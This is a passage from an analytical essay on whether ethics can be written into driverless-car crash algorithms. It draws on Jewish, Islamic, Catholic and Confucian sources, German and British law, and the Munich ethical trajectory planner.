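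In the siege, the victim will die whatever the others do, whereas the person hit by the deflected arrow would otherwise have lived. If only the outcomes mattered, handing someone over would be easier to justify than deflecting the arrow, but the Hazon Ish judged deflecting the arrow easier to justify. A formula that reproduces his judgment therefore needs a term for the kind of act, which Mikhail's diagrams supply.

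Abraham gives several reasons why authorities disagree about how widely the arrow case applies. The Hazon Ish wrote tentatively. His definition, taken alone, would also let someone save one person by deflecting an arrow into ten. Abraham is not prepared to call that a rescue, so the number of people must matter in a way the definition omits. Many authorities also hold that a person who must choose between one life and another should do nothing. They apply this even to someone who is falling and will crush a stranger below. Most say he is not required, or even allowed, to turn so that he dies instead.

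The purpose of the siege ruling is also disputed. Maimonides placed it among the laws of sanctifying God's name, and Abraham infers that it concerns a community's refusal to give in to terror and so has no bearing on a runaway car. He finds it "outrageous" that some rabbis, relying on such precedents, would forbid surgeons to separate conjoined twins when both will otherwise die. The ruling's placement is evidence for his reading, but weak grounds for setting aside a ruling that other authorities apply much more widely. Abraham also warns that a framework of concepts does not turn these questions into mathematics, since people still have to make choices within it.

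### Nevins's three steps

Nevins wrote his paper as a responsum, a formal answer to questions of religious law. The law committee of Conservative Judaism, which treats Jewish law as binding but open to development, approved it 18 to 0 in June 2019. The paper begins with a passage in the Talmud about two people in a desert. One has a canteen with enough water for only one of them to reach safety. If they share it, both will die. Ben Petora taught that they should share, so that neither has to watch the other die. Rabbi Akiva taught that the owner should drink, because "your life comes first".

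A second passage seems to support the opposite conclusion. A man told the sage Rava that the local ruler had ordered him to kill someone or die. Rava told him to accept death, and asked why he thought his blood was redder than the other man's. Nevins reconciles the two passages using the reasoning of Ephraim Oshry, a rabbi in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust. Oshry allowed people to save themselves even if this passively endangered others, but not to actively kill anyone. He used this distinction to justify Jewish officials' distribution of work permits to half the ghetto's workers, although it made the other half more likely to die.

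From these sources, Nevins derives an order of priorities for a car:

1. If a collision threatens, avoid danger to everyone nearby by swerving, slowing or accelerating.
2. If the car cannot avoid a collision, prevent death and severe injury, even at the cost of property.
3. If someone may die whatever the car does, protect its own occupants, while doing everything else possible for the pedestrian, such as braking or changing lanes.

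A programmer could encode most of this quickly, which counts against the claim that religious morality cannot be written down. The third step is harder, because the car may leave the road to spare a pedestrian only if doing so carries "little risk of fatality to the passengers". If staying on the road gives the pedestrian a 90% chance of dying and swerving gives the passenger a 2% chance, somebody has to decide whether 2% counts as little risk, because the Talmud gives no figure.

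The three steps also leave out the number of people at risk. Rabbi Akiva's case had one traveller on each side, but a car may have one passenger and ten people in front of it. Most people surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues wanted such a car to sacrifice its passenger, but they were less willing to buy one that would. Nevins's car is closer to the kind they would buy.

A more serious objection is that the canteen is a poor model of a crash. The traveller who drinks did not cause the other's thirst and can walk away, whereas the car is itself the danger to the pedestrian. Oshry's distinction between passive and active doesn't settle the matter either, because the planning software recomputes the car's path many times a second, and going straight on is as much its output as swerving. Halakha may assess what the car does to people rather than how its software works, but a rabbi also has to decide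 that before applying the precedent.

Nevins also rules that only humans may make life-and-death decisions and that they must authorise lethal actions, including in transport. Elsewhere he says that people should be consulted unless the delay would endanger life, as it always would in a crash. The two rulings are consistent only if approving the algorithm in advance counts as authorising its later actions.

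### Why the car is not a moral agent

Nevins uses halakha's old laws on acting through others to decide who is responsible for what a machine does. Normally, if one person sends another to steal, the thief is liable, because he should have obeyed God rather than the sender. The Talmud also discusses the case where the "agent" is a courtyard, which can acquire property for its owner when an object lands in it. Ravina held the owner liable because a courtyard has no obligations, and Rav Sama because it cannot refuse. Nevins thinks both reasons apply to today's machines, so liability stays with people, though he leaves open how to divide it among designers, makers, sellers and users.

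Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, reached a different conclusion from another precedent. They compared the driverless car to a loaded donkey, which walks by itself, rather than a yoked ox, which the ploughman controls, and concluded that passengers should not have to pay for accidents they could not have foreseen. Everyone in the disagreement knows that the car steers itself, but they differ over which animal, tool or piece of ground it most resembles.

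Jewish writers have also asked whether something made by people could join the community. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, whose ancestor had supposedly created a golem (an artificial man of clay), decided that such a creature could not count towards the ten people needed for public prayer. Nevins reaches a similar verdict about AI, arguing that a machine has no sense of its own mortality and feels neither guilt nor responsibility. Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell (2020), in *From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague*, reject personhood for machines on different grounds. They worry less that machines lack a soul than that people who hand over their moral decisions will stop developing as moral agents. This objection would apply even to a conscious car. Yet they suggest that people could train machines on core religious texts, much as people learn by reading and reflecting on them.

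### The programmer and the driver

Mois Navon, an ordained rabbi and engineer, helped found the engineering side of Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company. Divrei Navon's *About Mois Navon* credits him with designing its EyeQ family of chips. YU News' *Mois Navon, Self-Driving Cars and the Trolley Problem* (2020) reports on a talk at Yeshiva University in which he went through many Jewish texts and concluded that they give no clear-cut guidance for cars. The commentators were writing about a person who sees real people in front of him and must decide now whether to kill some of them, whereas a programmer writes code that will reach the road perhaps two years later and may never encounter such a case.

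Navon thinks this difference changes the answer. The car should save the many at the expense of the individual, because the programmer is raising everyone's chance of survival rather than choosing between known people. Suppose, for example, that a future crash will involve six people, five in the road and one on the pavement, and nobody knows which of the six they will be. Each person has a 5/6 chance of surviving if cars swerve to save the five, and a 1/6 chance if cars stay on course.

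Navon's reasoning would also justify policies that halakha forbids people to carry out. Imagine a town of a hundred people that decides in advance to draw lots if attackers ever demand a victim. Each resident then has a 99% chance of surviving a siege, compared with none if they refuse and the attackers keep their word. By Navon's reasoning they should adopt the policy, but the siege ruling forbids them to carry it out. He could answer that the townspeople would still have to seize a particular neighbour on the day, whereas no person does anything to the pedestrian on the day of a crash. That difference is real, but it gives a great deal of moral weight to the fact that a machine acts last. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position. People who usually walk alone would do worse under Navon's rule than people who walk in groups.

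Abraham provisionally reaches the opposite conclusion on the same question. He considers whether a programmer is only an indirect cause, since the owner chose to use the car, but concludes that the programmer has the same status as the driver. A programmer may therefore program whatever a driver may do, and should refuse to write a forbidden instruction. Abraham's one new worry is that every car with the same software will make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different mistakes, which may partly offset one another. He still rejects keeping driverless cars off the road until these dilemmas are settled, because people are allowed to drive without knowing the answers and he expects the cars to save many lives.

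Navon would leave the choice to governments. He says that programmers, technology suppliers, carmakers and owners all have conflicts of interest, and that Mobileye would program what its customers asked for. Abraham offers a religious argument that also supports this. In the disputed story of Coventry, British leaders let the Germans bomb the city to avoid revealing that they had broken the Enigma code. Abraham argues that a government represents everyone, including the people of Coventry, so its decision is in a sense theirs. He adds that halakha offers little guidance on this kind of public decision because it developed for two thousand years without a state.

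### One crash in two traditions

The Muslim jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, imagined an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives and will kill everyone if the defenders hold their fire. He allowed the defenders to shoot, although innocent captives would die, because the benefit met three conditions: it was necessary, it was certain, and it concerned the whole community. He did not allow passengers on a sinking ship to save themselves by throwing one person overboard, because a shipload of people is not the whole community and he saw no basis for choosing the victim by lot.

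In Islamic law, *maslaha* is roughly the human welfare that the law exists to protect. Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, use the concept and the works of classical jurists to assess the choices engineers could program into a car for an unavoidable crash. Elmahjub is a legal scholar and Qadir a computer scientist, both at Qatar University. They find two distinct views in the jurists' works of how to preserve life. One resembles ethics based on duties, and the other resembles ethics based on consequences. An engineer who wants a car to follow Islamic law will therefore have to choose which jurists to follow.

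Someone sent the Israeli rabbi Yitzchak Zilberstein three questions about driverless cars. In the first, the car cannot stop. If it goes straight, it will kill several people, say five, and if it turns, it will kill one. Before a programmer can write any code, a rabbi or a Muslim jurist has to interpret the law at each point in this table.

| Point to interpret | Halakha | Fiqh |
|---|---|---|
| Which precedent fits | The siege (go straight) or the arrow (turn) | Al-Ghazali's cases (go straight) or the maxim about the lesser evil (turn) |
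| Whether five people are a public | Authorities disagree, and no number is agreed | Probably not, if the whole community must be at risk |
| How certain the deaths must be | Unclear, since the attackers in the siege might relent | Certain, on al-Ghazali's conditions |
| Who performs the act | The programmer as if driving, or someone setting a policy | A jurist must find a suitable analogy |

The ruling depends mostly on which precedent a jurist chooses. Turning the car is more like shooting past the captives than throwing a passenger overboard, because the one death doesn't help to save the five. Al-Ghazali would then apply his three conditions, and saving five pedestrians would not meet the third. A jurist who starts from the principle of the lesser evil can reach the opposite result within the same tradition. Analogy also matters for compensation. In *Autonomous vehicles and tortious liability*,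 Omoola (2018) finds that existing Islamic rules can guide Muslim countries on accidents involving driverless cars.

Once someone has filled in the table, the program is a few lines long. In Goodall's terms, the obstacle is articulating the judgement, not translating it for a computer. Jurists publish their reasons for choosing one precedent over another, and later jurists criticise them. A defender of the inheritance argument could argue that this choice is still the intuition nobody can write down. That may be so, but the published reasons provide far more material to work with than Haidt's volunteers did when they could say only that the siblings had done wrong.

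Written rules also don't show which of them a community still follows. The Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, gives a man priority over a woman when only one can be saved. Nevins's algorithm doesn't include this rule. A machine that learned halakha only from its texts might well include it, unless those texts also explained how present-day rabbis handle the passage. Some decisions also belong to the person concerned. Abraham mentions that someone may volunteer to die to save many. A passenger could make that choice, but a car that made it for her would be sacrificing her without her consent.

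### What the Vatican thinks machines lack

Catholics also have written moral rules, such as double effect, but the Vatican's main statement on AI is about who can judge. Two Vatican departments published the statement, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025. Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes two sides of human intelligence. *Intellectus* is an immediate grasp of the truth, and *ratio* is step-by-step reasoning. People need both, but *intellectus* comes before argument and makes it possible, which gives intuition a higher standing than it has in Haidt's account.

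The Vatican holds that AI works within a logical and mathematical framework, and that its training is unlike human growth. People understand the world through their bodies and relationships. They can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and no device that works only with data has such experiences. A machine also has no conscience drawing it towards the good, and it cannot make a free choice and answer for the result. Its note on AI therefore concludes that only humans are moral agents, and that people are responsible for decisions made with AI. In a June 2025 message to a conference in Rome, Pope Leo XIV also warned against confusing access to data with intelligence.

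These claims are about judging as people do, so a Catholic can consistently believe that driverless cars drive better than people but make no judgments. The Vatican's position, like the objection of Purves and his co-authors to autonomous weapons, doesn't depend on morality being impossible to codify.

*Antiqua et nova* repeats Pope Francis's 2024 statement to G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He was speaking of war, but taken literally and applied to roads, his words would rule out any crash algorithm that selects a victim, including the one Nevins proposes. Avoiding that result again requires saying that the engineers and officials made the choice when they approved the rule. People who accept that answer for cars will need to explain why it doesn't also excuse a weapon whose targeting rules a general approved a year earlier.

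### Ten Confucian principles on a simulated motorway

Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, tried something close to what Goltz and colleagues had suggested, using Confucian texts, though without training a model on them. They had a language model extract 40 candidate keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then merged and pruned these by hand into ten principles: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness.

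Next, they selected 135 traffic scenes from more than 3,000 generated in a motorway simulator. For each scene, the model chose the relevant principles, wrote out its reasoning and picked an action. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, checked the results for both Confucian meaning and sensible driving, and corrected them. The finished system, CPW-Drive, gives a language model a written description of the current traffic and the three most similar stored cases. The model then chooses whether to keep going, speed up, slow down or change lanes.

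To find similar cases, the system compares the positions of the surrounding cars. The similarity of a car in the present scene to one in a stored scene is

*e*^(−*x*²/100 − *y*²/5.32)

where *x* and *y* are the differences in their positions along and across the road, in metres. A car 5 metres further along scores 0.78, but one in the next lane scores only 0.10. The system adds up the scores for all pairs of cars and adjusts for how many there are. It then gives 70% of the weight to present positions and 30% to where the cars will be a second later. A rabbi chooses between the siege and the arrow by asking what kind of act each one involves. CPW-Drive chooses its precedents by geometry.

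A run counted as a success if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The researchers did 200 runs in each of three settings with increasingly heavy traffic, and also tested versions with parts removed or replaced.

| Version | Success, lightest traffic | Success, middle setting | Success, heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPW-Drive | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Best rival system | 85% | 63.5% | 47% |
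| No stored cases | 84% | 70% | 57% |
| Stored cases without Confucian principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| General safety rules in place of the principles | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Cases without principles, plus an instruction to drive conservatively | 93% | 76% | 55% |

Both the driving examples and the Confucian principles seem to help. From the lightest traffic to the heaviest, examples without any philosophy raise the success rate by 1.5, 7 and 10 percentage points over no examples, and adding the principles raises it by a further 7.5, 9 and 5 points. The principles therefore account for more of the gain in light traffic, and the examples for more of it in heavy traffic. The 5-point gain from the principles in heavy traffic is small enough that it could be due to chance.

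Bi and colleagues argue that the Confucian principles do more than make the car cautious. The instruction to drive conservatively matched them in light traffic, but it made the car much slower and failed more often when the road was busy. Their argument is reasonable but limited. More surprisingly, safety rules did worse than no principles at all in heavier traffic. Evidently the wording of the guidance can change a language model's driving a good deal, for better or worse, whatever its ethical merit. The researchers didn't test principles from another tradition, such as Aristotle's virtues or the Buddhist precepts, so it is impossible to tell whether the gain came from Confucian ideas in particular or would have come from any sensible list of virtues. The philosopher's corrections to the cases may also explain some of the gain.

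In one of their examples, the virtues may have had little effect on the decision. The car is travelling at about 22 metres per second, with a car 43 metres ahead and another in the left lane only 4 metres ahead. The model chooses to stay in its lane, and its explanation lists wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence. A driver who knew nothing about Confucian values would do the same, because moving left would cause a crash. In a separate check, 40 such responses averaged 4.4 out of 5 on an existing tool for scoring Confucian values. But the model had been told to reason from these values, so its answers were bound to mention them.

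A test of moral judgement would need a case where Confucians and others disagree, or where two Confucian principles conflict. Avoiding collisions on a motorway is not such a case, since everyone on the road wants the same outcome. *Writing a Moral Code* describes one from the *Analects*. A governor praised a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that where he came from, fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was uprightness. Devotion to one's parents is among the most distinctive Confucian values, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* is one of the 131 books that Bi and colleagues used. Such devotion is not among their ten principles, presumably because it has little to do with changing lanes, but it would matter a great deal if a car had to choose between its owner's father and a stranger.

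## German and British law on how a driverless car must decide

People of all religions and none share the roads, so a state that licenses driverless cars needs rules they can all accept. Germany's road traffic law includes a few prohibitions that apply in crashes. Britain is instead adopting a general standard that a driverless car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a phrase the government has not defined.

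### Twenty rules from an ethics commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, technologists, car executives and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules the following June. Many concern practical matters such as data, hacking and liability. One allows the cars to be licensed only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Another requires engineers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by making cars drive defensively or keeping them to roads they can handle.

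Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The Commission found even this ranking difficult, because damage to property can injure people later, such as when a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its power grid. It adopted the rule anyway, because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most accidents.

Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The Commission thought these decisions depend on the situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour. It concluded that nobody can clearly standardise them or program them to be "ethically unquestionable", and that no technical system can replace a responsible driver's moral judgement. This is close to the conclusion of the inheritance argument, but it applies only to rare crashes, and Rules 7 and 9 give programmers fairly definite instructions.

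Rule 8 relies on a distinction in criminal law between acting unlawfully and being culpable. In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's trolley paper, the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. German courts can find that someone in this position acted unlawfully and still excuse him, because they judge him afterwards and can consider the special circumstances. A programmer has to decide in advance, for every similar case. The Commission therefore concluded that such verdicts can't readily be turned into programming instructions. That seems right, since excusing a desperate driver is different from recommending what he did. But the car must still be programmed to respond somehow, and the Commission's argument doesn't show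 that every instruction would be wrong.

The Commission also worried about self-determination. Its example was a driver on a hillside road who must either go over a cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. A human driver can choose whether to accept death, but if software decides, someone else has made that choice for the driver, even if it is the morally correct one. The loss may be smaller than the Commission supposed, because a driver with half a second to react hardly has time to choose, and a robotaxi passenger has already given up every other driving decision. The argument is stronger against a law that would force every car to sacrifice its passengers.

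When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

### A child and an old woman

The German parliament turned part of this into binding law in 2021. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the amended Road Traffic Act took effect on 28 July of that year and allows vehicles without drivers in approved areas. Each vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

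1. It must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
2. If it can't avoid damage altogether, it must give the protection of human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Suppose the brakes of a driverless shuttle fail as a child crosses one lane and an old woman crosses the other. Most visitors to the Moral Machine would save the child. The German conditions don't allow the shuttle to choose based on age. It may choose on other grounds, such as which lane lets it lose more speed before impact. If the lanes differ only in who is crossing, the law doesn't determine which one the shuttle should take.

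A rule against considering age in a crash is one of the easiest moral rules to encode, because a programmer can leave age out of the cost function. Compliance is harder to check in a trained network, which may have learned to favour children from human drivers even if nobody wrote such a rule. An inspector could run the same simulated crash many times, changing only the pedestrians' ages, and see whether the car's path changes. The simulation would have to start after the crash had become unavoidable, because in ordinary traffic a good driver slows down for children, who may run into the road.

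The ban is harder to justify when one person is frailer than the other. Suppose the impact would give the child a 10% chance of dying and the old woman a 30% chance (the numbers are invented). A car that minimised expected deaths would hit the child. It would use age to predict injury, without rating either life as more valuable. But the government lists age and physical constitution among the characteristics a car may not weigh, in a memorandum published with the bill by the Bundestag, the German parliament, and this appears to rule out the calculation too.

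The memorandum bases the ban on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity and on the right to life. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the same guarantee to a law on hijacked aircraft, ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. On this view everyone has an equal claim to the state's protection, whatever their age. A bystander who instinctively saves the child wrongs nobody, but a state that ordered every car to do so would be making the road more dangerous for old people to cross. Majority support would not remove their complaint, since constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

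Age differs from sex and social status in one way that supports the common intuition favouring the young. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule favouring the young would protect most people when they have most to lose. But people who were already old when the rule came in would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited. That is a good reason not to introduce such a rule now, though a weaker one for rejecting the intuition itself. The preference for the young also shifts with the wording of survey questions, which makes it a poor basis for limiting anyone's constitutional rights.

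### Five people and one

Rabbi Zilberstein's correspondent asked about a car that will kill five people if it goes straight and one if it turns. German law gives no clear answer, because an engineer could take its duty to reduce damage as a reason to turn, or its guarantee of dignity as a reason to go straight.

The Ethics Commission had found support for both. A programmer doesn't know who the future victims will be. If a program that minimises deaths lowers the risk to every road user equally, adopting it was in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. Navon's argument about programmers is much the same and is open to the same objection. Yet the Commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not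 agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. The legislature put the ban on weighing personal characteristics into the statute but left out the ban on offsetting.

The court's ruling on hijacked aircraft may not help much with driverless cars. Shooting down an airliner kills everyone on board, whereas swerving a car usually changes only the chances of injury. Suppose a swerve exposes one cyclist to a 1% risk and removes a 20% risk to five pedestrians. Few people would call that sacrificing the cyclist, but most German constitutional lawyers would if the cyclist's risk were 99%. There is no obvious point between those two figures at which comparing risks becomes offsetting one life against others.

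Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think it plausible that the law follows the Kantian view that lives must not be offset against one another, but they ask for a clear statement on this. (Lütge was a member of the Ethics Commission.) They also note that the statute doesn't define "personal characteristics". If a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing legally, it is unclear whether obeying the law counts as such a characteristic. They consider these gaps less urgent while driverless vehicles operate only in limited areas.

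A government ordinance of June 2022 added a rule for cars that can save their occupants only by endangering people outside. Such a car must not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. The European Union adopted a similar rule that August. Nevins's third step, which protects the occupants first, appears to break both rules.

### Asking a person to approve

The Bundestag memorandum includes a case almost identical to Lin's branch example. Drivers pass the obstacle one after another, watching and accommodating the oncoming traffic. The government expected that driverless cars would not at first be able to handle every such situation. It also acknowledged that strictly obeying traffic law may conflict with everyday situations that people resolve by cooperating.

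If a driverless car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, German law requires it to stop safely first. The car then proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene to a human, called the technical supervisor, who approves or refuses. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The same procedure can get a car past a traffic light that is stuck on red. The car must reject any instruction from the supervisor that would endanger someone.

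Programmers therefore don't have to decide in advance how much a solid line matters when nobody is coming. But the procedure works only when there is time to ask, so the car must deal with sudden problems alone. If cars can't follow a traffic rule at all, perhaps because it requires communication with other road users or because no machine can implement it, the law limits where they may drive. For example, the government suggested that some areas with unguarded level crossings might be unsuitable. The government therefore accepted part of step 3 of the inheritance argument for certain traffic rules, and licensed driverless cars anyway.

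### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British transport secretary decides whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. To judge safety, the transport secretary must consult a Statement of Safety Principles. The government must write this statement to help ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads become safer overall.

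The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the phrase comes from the law on human motorists. Someone who drives below the standard of a competent and careful driver commits careless driving, and someone who falls far below it commits dangerous driving. Magistrates and juries have no formula for applying the standard, so they consider what they would expect of such a driver. The Act therefore makes the law on machines depend on tacit human judgement, which it does not define.

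The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low. The department answers that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could prevent injuries. The consultation ran until 9 September. The final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

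Under the draft's ten principles, cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, adapt to the weather and respond to emergency services, among other things. None of the principles covers how a car should choose a victim, but cars should minimise potential harm and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users. They should also be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. This differs from the weighing by age that Germany forbids, because a car that slows down outside a school or a care home protects the people there without sacrificing anyone else.

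The United Nations has adopted nearly the same benchmark. Its forum on vehicle regulations approved the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The draft quoted by the Department for Transport called for systems at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits and report on how the cars perform in use. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of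 the technology.

### Testing a standard without a definition

The Department for Transport asked the public and the industry what makes driving careful and competent, but no clear definition emerged. Participants in six public workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they could readily describe how a careful and competent driver behaves. The department therefore wants to test how vehicles behave. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' marking framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, using as its model a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

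These methods require someone who can recognise good driving, but nobody has to write down the rules for it, so they can be used even if good driving cannot be codified. McDowell's discussion of pupils and teachers helps to explain why a machine is still harder to test than a person. A short driving test works for humans because examiners can take a great deal for granted. A learner who waits for a man with a pram will almost certainly wait for a woman in a wheelchair. A machine might treat the two differently, so a regulator has to test many more situations, including some that no examiner would think to try on a person. The department expects evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads.

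It rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. A short calculation shows why. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile driven, the chance that a fleet covers *m* miles without a death is

*e*^(−*rm*)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than this, a regulator needs it to drive so far without a death that a fleet no safer than this would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. *m* must therefore be at least 3/*r*. At the American rate that the Etzionis cited, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. A pilot scheme of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 55 years to cover that distance. Minor collisions are more common, so a regulator could get an answer from them sooner, but the department says local collision records are sometimes unreliable and risks differ between types of road. Figures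 from British roads would also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on those roads.

Statistics become more useful once cars are in service, and the transport secretary must report on their performance every year. Under the draft, any comparison should be with human drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, because otherwise a car could pass by being safer than drunk drivers. The department cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but it treats this as evidence that the cars are better than an average driver, which is a lower standard.

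### Who fills the gaps

Engineers have to decide before a car goes on sale how much it should slow down beside a children's ball game, and the word "careful" doesn't specify a speed. The German Ethics Commission's point about hindsight applies here, because courts developed the standard by judging drivers after the event. Defenders of the British approach can reply that a precise rule would fail in unforeseen cases, as it does for Goodall's car behind the branch, while a vague standard can become clearer as decisions accumulate. That would require regulators to publish their reasons, much as rabbis and courts do. The German Commission recommended that an independent public agency study the lessons of accidents, and the British Act provides for independent investigations.

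A more serious worry is that vague or silent laws leave moral choices to manufacturers. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) argues that moral preferences cannot be formally specified because they depend on context and differ between people, and it calls for a public framework of principles. The claim about formal specification is too strong, since formulas predicted people's judgements well in the food-donation project, but the call for public principles does not depend on it. Kriebitz and colleagues also call for such a framework, arguing that companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide where ethics gives no clear answer.

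The German government argued that a list of rulings on particular dilemmas would always have gaps, so the law should state general rules. That explains why the statute doesn't cover cliffs or runaway shuttles, but not why it omits whether a car should save the greater number of people. "Save the greater number" and "never count lives" are both general rules, each as short as the ban on weighing age, and parliament could have chosen either. Because it didn't, a manufacturer whose software can count pedestrians has to make that choice.

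Public consultation might give such choices more legitimacy, and it doesn't always support the preferences that the Moral Machine found. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving urban bus service. They found broad support for protecting all road users equally and for never taking risks to save time or money. These answers about principles were closer to German law than the choices people made between drawings of victims in the Moral Machine.

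They were less consistent about whether a self-driving vehicle may break the law. Workshop participants strongly suggested that it must always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents wanted it to break a rule if that would prevent an injury. Reed and colleagues suspect that some differences arose because people understood the scenarios differently. They propose showing people simulations of self-driving vehicles in controlled situations, asking which behaviour is acceptable, and using the answers to help set the software's parameters.

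## The Munich planner: ethical principles turned into a driving cost

Public opinion can set a car's moral parameters only if the car's software has some. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with such parameters. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich, turned five ethical principles into formulas, and anyone can download the code. Their planner is a direct test of step 3 of the inheritance argument, because people wrote its ethics by hand.

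### Many small decisions instead of one

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a driverless car is not in the position of a bystander at a trolley switch, who makes a single choice and knows exactly who will die. The car's sensors have a limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the software is processing it. The car therefore works with probabilities, choosing an action partly for its later effects, observing the result, updating its estimates and choosing again. Engineers call a mathematical model of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process. Roff illustrates planning ahead with a tired writer who has a paper to finish. A nap would be pleasant now, but the writer gets more sleep overall by drinking a coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early.

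Roff also objects to training cars on trolley cases. A system that learns from rewards needs hundreds or thousands of practice runs, and somebody has to decide beforehand which results to reward, so a car can't discover the right answer through practice. In Roff's words, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Trolley cases can still be useful, and Patrick Lin defends them as a way to isolate questions such as whether the number of people harmed matters. A planner's designers have to answer that question too, although they apply the answer to small risks rather than certain deaths.

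### Probability times harm

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) described a car on a two-lane bridge with an oncoming bus veering into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash only if the bus swerves back in time. Goodall suggested scoring each path by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He thought severity was the morally difficult part, since it puts deaths, injuries and damaged property on one scale. He concluded that there was "no obvious way to effectively encode complex human morals in software".

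The Munich planner uses the same multiplication. The risk to a road user is

*R* = *p* × *H*

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues made harm easier to define by leaving out property and declining to rank death against lifelong injury. In their model, *H* is roughly the chance that a collision of a given kind causes a serious injury, which they estimated from American crash records.

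Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes someone's speed. When *A* and *B* collide, the change for *A* is

*m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × (their speed relative to each other)

where *m* is mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. The model also has separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without protection.

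The crash records made a hit on the driver's side look worse than the same hit on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers corrected for this bias by treating both sides alike. They also left out age and sex, which makes the estimate less accurate for frail people but keeps the planner within the German ban on weighing personal characteristics.

The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is. The chance of a collision varies along a path, so the planner takes the highest value of *p* × *H* on the path as each person's risk. The planner can't require zero risk, because the car would then never move.

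### Five principles in one formula

At each step, the planner calculates every road user's risk on each possible path. It then applies five principles:

1. Lowest total risk. Add up everyone's risks and divide by the number of road users, *n*. The result is *J*<sub>B</sub>.
2. Equality. Take the difference between the risks of each pair of road users and average these differences. The result is *J*<sub>E</sub>.
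3. Worst case. Take the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and raise it to a power *γ* of at least 1. The result is *J*<sub>M</sub>.
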